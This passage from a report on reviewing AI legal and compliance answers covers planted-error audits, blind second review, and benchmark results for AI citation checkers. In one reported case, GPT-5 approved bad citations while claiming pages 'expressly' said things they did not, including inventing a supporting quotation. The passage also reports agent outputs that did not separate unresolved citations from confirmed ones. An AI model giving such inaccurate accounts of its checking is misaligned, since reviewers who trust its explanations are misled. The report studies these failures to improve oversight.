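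These experiments also differ from compliance work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong options. A compliance officer who edits an AI memo makes dozens of small decisions about wording and scope, and may accept one bad sentence while correcting the rest.

### Routines for the whole department

Some safeguards change how a department organises its reviews rather than what appears on the screen. Three common suggestions are planting test errors, adding a second reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer, and concentrating review on the most serious decisions. No published trial appears to have tested any of them on people who check AI answers about rules.

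#### Planted errors

A department could occasionally replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one, record whether the reviewer catches it, and reveal the error before anyone acts on it. Airport security already tests screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags and records whether the screeners notice.

Planting errors would give the department a detection rate for its own staff and tool, and give reviewers the quick feedback that compliance work normally lacks. The puzzle-solvers who received feedback and pay rejected about twice as many wrong answers. But planted errors are informative only if they resemble the tool's real ones. Invented section numbers are easy to plant and catch, so a department that used only those could record a high detection rate even if its reviewers missed every exception the tool left out.

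Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. If a tool gets 2% of its answers wrong and the department plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see twice as many errors as before and may become more alert. This is fine if the planting continues indefinitely, because the measured rate then describes the department's normal routine. A one-week test would probably overstate the share of errors reviewers normally catch. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also start rejecting correct answers, so the department should count these wrong rejections too.

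#### A second reviewer who has not seen the answer

A blind second reviewer, unlike the senior solicitors at Pinsent Masons, gets only the question and the facts and researches the answer separately. This is one of the few routines that can reveal an omission.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a relevant rule 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the second reviewer starts from the AI's answer, she is likely to miss whatever the first one missed, and the joint miss rate rises towards 20%. Reviewers who don't see the earlier answer are not fully independent either, since an obscure rule is hard for everyone to find.

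The Los Angeles project offers indirect evidence, because Worledge and colleagues used independent reviews to build an answer key. At least three law students reviewed each case separately, and the majority view on each requirement became the correct answer. Before that vote, the reviewers agreed 88% of the time on the last payment date and 97% of the time on the chain of ownership, so separate reviews did reveal some doubtful items. Each reviewer spent about 14 minutes per case. The researchers did not test whether separate reviews caught more errors than ordinary supervision.

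High agreement can also be misleading. Nearly all the cases had a valid chain of ownership, so two reviewers who approved everything without reading it would have agreed almost every time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65 for that requirement, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A compliance department whose blind reviewers agree 97% of the time should look at how they did on the few difficult questions.

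#### Concentrating on serious decisions

Blind review of every answer would cost more than not using AI at all, so a department has to choose which answers to review this way. Holmes proposes concentrating human review on high-stakes decisions and setting a different tolerance for error for each type of task. An accuracy shortfall of ten points might be acceptable in an analysis of employee sentiment but not in deciding whether a whistleblower has suffered retaliation.

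The evidence behind this proposal comes from tests of AI models, so it does not show that reviewers with fewer answers to check catch a larger share of the errors. Reviewers might spend the extra time on each answer, or they might read the ten serious answers at the same pace as they used to read a hundred mixed ones and finish sooner. A department could find out by planting errors in both the serious and the routine answers before and after the change.

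It would also have to revisit its choices regularly. Holmes reports that newer models scored 17 percentage points higher than older ones released within the previous nine months, so a task that needed close review last year may need less now. A task may also need more review after a regulator rewrites a rule that the tool used to get right.

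## Software that checks citations, and its limits

A department that can't afford a second human review of every answer may buy software to do some of the checking. Citation checkers look up the sources a document cites and flag any that seem to be cited wrongly. They do parts of this job very well, but reviewers can also trust them too much.

### A test with planted errors

The most detailed public test is LePhantomCite, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built alongside their experiment on invented citations in ChatGPT models. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a case decided, and 258 of them are wrong.

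Recall and precision, the two measures used in document review, also apply to citation checkers. Recall is the share of errors that the checker flags, which is equivalent to a reviewer's detection rate. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors.

The main checker in the test is an AI agent that chooses each action in light of the results so far. It works roughly like this:

1. It lists every case citation in the excerpt, along with any quotation or legal claim attached to it, and marks each item "pending".
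2. It looks up each citation in CourtListener, the free case database, to see whether the case exists and has the right name.
3. It opens the decision and searches for the quoted words and for support for the claim.
4. If the database has nothing, it searches the web.
5. After each action it updates its list, marking items correct or hallucinated or leaving them pending. It stops when it has finished or has taken 30 steps.

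With GPT-5 as the model, the agent averaged about 15 steps per excerpt and found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors when it judged the excerpts without looking anything up. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody appears to have published their scores on this benchmark.

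| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Real citation with another case's name | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

The perfect score on invented cases slightly overstates real-world performance. The researchers made these citations by attaching random numbers to nonexistent series of law reports, whereas a chatbot usually invents a case in a real series. The altered quotations kept their original meaning, so missing one would often do little harm. Misstated holdings are the most dangerous errors in the table, and the GPT-5 agent missed about one in six of them.

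The agent also found mistakes that the researchers had not planted. When the researchers looked into its apparent false alarms, they discovered more than ten errors by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. Most were slips, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", but the lawyers had not caught them before filing in an appeals court.

### What closed databases do to the results

American court decisions are public, but no free service has all of them. About a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers, because official page numbers often come from commercial publishers. CourtListener also has no information on whether a case is still good law.

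The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and about 11% for Claude Code. The better agents looked elsewhere before deciding. For example, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* in the database, but it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and correctly accepted the citation.

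That kind of corroboration was safe for briefs written before 2022, but it is less safe now that invented cases have appeared in court filings and even in judges' orders. One false citation could seem to confirm another. A firm should get better results with a paid database, although the researchers did not test one.

### Supplying the source text

Checking a citation is easier when the software has the source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. A model received the full decision and one claim, and labeled the claim supported, refuted or not found in the text. The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time.

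In this test, the model doesn't have to find the decision, deal with a gap in a database, work out which sentence depends on which citation, or divide 30 steps among several cases. The results of two models tested on both benchmarks give a rough idea of how much this helps. As an agent in LePhantomCite, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 60% of misstated holdings, while in PARCEL it rejected 90% of the claims that lacked support. The figures for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, were 51% and 91%. The two benchmarks contain different errors, so having the source text may not account for the whole gap.

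Gemini 3 Flash still accepted 3.5% of unsupported claims as supported, and the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 19%. Across all seven models, the error rate was 4.3% for claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% for claims that it never addressed. To reject a claim that the decision never addressed, a model has to detect that something is absent from a long text.

Demir and Canbaz found that models sometimes filled gaps in a decision with legal knowledge from their training. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident, while the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. Most models accepted the claim. That seems excusable because the claim described the section accurately, but relying on training would be dangerous if the legislature had rewritten the section after the model was trained.

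AI models also miss many wrong page numbers, even when they are given the text of the cited page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations and either swapped in a different case or changed only the page number, then gave 14 model configurations the text at the new location. The models caught 93% to 100% of the swaps to an unrelated case. When only the page number had changed, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim by chance, so the true rates could be slightly higher.

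*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's summary of the LePhantomCite research, attributes GPT-5's weak results on wrong pages to missing page numbers rather than to the model. But Verma's models were given the page and still missed many of these errors, because they tended to accept a page if it was about the right subject. Better access to pages would therefore solve only part of the problem.

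In one example, a brief quoted a court on reading statements in context, and the altered citation led to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that wasn't on the page. Verma examined page errors that GPT-5 had missed, and in about two thirds of them, GPT-5's explanation included the false claim that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something. A reviewer who read the explanation instead of the page would be more confident in a bad citation.

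### When most flags are false

A citation checker's precision depends heavily on what share of the citations are wrong. In LePhantomCite, about a quarter are wrong, a far higher share than in most documents.

An illustrative memo has 50 citations, two of them false. The checker catches 84% of false citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, so on average it will flag about 1.7 false citations (84% of 2) and 4.8 good ones (10% of 48). Roughly one flag in four is correct. If 12 of the 50 citations were false, the same checker would flag about ten false citations and four good ones, and nearly three flags in four would be correct.

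The 10% is an assumption. The published precision and recall figures give a rough estimate of how the two agents would do on the same memo, if they performed as they did in the test.

| Checker | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checker | 1.7 | 4.8 | 26% |
| GPT-5 agent | 1.7 | about 19 | 8% |
| Claude Code | 1.3 | about 3 | 29% |

The estimates count each false alarm as a separate citation, although an agent can flag the same citation more than once. They still suggest that the agent with the higher recall could be worse to work with.

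Even the illustrative checker is worth using if the reviewer opens every flag. At five minutes a citation, checking six or seven flags would take her about half an hour, compared with more than four hours for all 50 citations. But a reviewer who dismisses every flag without looking will be right about three times in four. There is a 22% chance that the first five flags she opens are all false, in which case she may well conclude that the tool is useless. Bo and colleagues warned similarly about messages that people see every time.

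Stricter instructions don't solve this. Verma told the models to look for the exact quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on topic. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode then caught 73% of wrong pages, up from 60%, but it also flagged 20% of good citations, up from 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarm rate rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms, up only from 4% to 5%, but it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

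### Trusting a clean report

False alarms at least make a person check something, but a report with no flags gives them a reason to stop checking. The errors that remain are the kinds the software is worst at finding. If a document had equal numbers of the five types of error in LePhantomCite, about two thirds of the errors the GPT-5 agent missed would be wrong page numbers, another quarter would be misstated holdings, and none would be invented cases.

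A report can also show no errors because the software didn't finish checking. The GPT-5 agent reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and running out of steps explained more than a third of the misses the researchers analysed. In other cases it stopped before checking everything. The output contained only the passages it judged to be wrong, so readers couldn't tell an item still marked "pending" from one it had confirmed. A firm buying a checker should insist that the report list unresolved citations separately.

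Relying too heavily on a checker can let through errors that it doesn't look for. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of the misread provisions in her department's AI answers and a fifth of the missing rules. The department adds a checker that catches 84% of the misread provisions but doesn't look for missing rules. If she works as carefully as before, and her misses are independent of the checker's, together they catch 92% of the misread provisions and still a fifth of the missing rules. If she instead files every answer the checker doesn't flag, detection of misread provisions falls to 84%, still well above the 50% she caught alone, but detection of missing rules falls to zero because nobody is looking for them.

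No published experiment appears to have measured what reviewers do with a citation checker's report. Verma mentions false reassurance as a risk but did not test people. The closest evidence comes from Lyell's study of medical students, who used software that checked their prescriptions. They did better when it gave correct alerts, but looked things up less when it missed a danger. This suggests that a good citation checker will help people with the errors it covers, but will discourage them from looking for other errors when it flags nothing.

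### What the checkers leave out of compliance work

LePhantomCite, PARCEL and Verma's test all concern American court decisions, and Verma excluded statutes and regulations. We can therefore only guess how well a checker would handle a notification rule, though for some errors there is reason to be fairly hopeful. The AI's answer about the overnight card misread section 14 by leaving out material changes to an existing activity. Demir and Canbaz planted errors of this type by changing a claim's conditions, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", and the seven models averaged 97% accuracy on them. A checker given the whole of section 14 would have a good chance of catching the misreading.

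#### Rules no longer in force

Citation-checking software can use a record of which documents have replaced which to catch superseded rules, but such records have gaps. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested the effect of those gaps in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using 48 internet technical standards that newer standards had replaced. Each model saw an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old standard and its replacement.

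When the record was correct, the models caught almost every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the old standards as in force.

| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
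| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The pattern looks much like automation bias, with one program relying on another, although Shah and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The models made no comment on most of the citations they missed, so a reviewer would have seen no warning about them.

When warned that the record might omit replacements, the models other than Gemma again caught most of the replaced standards they had started to miss, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, compared with none before the warning. These were technical standards, not laws, but a compliance department that keeps its own list of amendments could easily create the same problem. It would do better to look up each citation in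 the list with ordinary software and have the model read the texts without seeing the list.

A citation checker also needs the version of the law that applied when the events took place. Prior and colleagues give the example of a German auditor who carelessly approved a company's accounts in March 2020, causing a loss of €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the current version sets the cap at €1.5 million. A checker that used the current text would wrongly confirm that the company can recover the full loss.

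For case law, the checker has to recognise when a later court has overruled a decision. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models did worse on older cases and relied on simple logic, such as ruling out an earlier case overruling a later one, without following the courts' reasoning.

#### Facts and missing rules

A citation checker compares an answer with its sources. It has no information about how the company's card works, so it can't determine whether holding balances overnight is a "material change". Someone could give it the product documents too, but none of these tests covers that task.

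Missing rules are harder still to detect. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models notice them. Each of ten models read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of five holdings the court had cited, or "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding in 67% of those passages, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 38%. These are cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better, but a firm would probably use cheap models to check thousands of citations.

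Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when a second, specialised model agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The change is worthwhile if a wrong citation does much more harm than an unnecessary review, as it usually would when a product launch depends on the answer.

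The models in this test had "none of these" as an explicit option, which ordinary citation checkers may not offer. With that option, a checker that received the card answer and section 14 might report that section 14 does not settle the question, but it would have to search beyond the cited sources to find the customer-money regulation.
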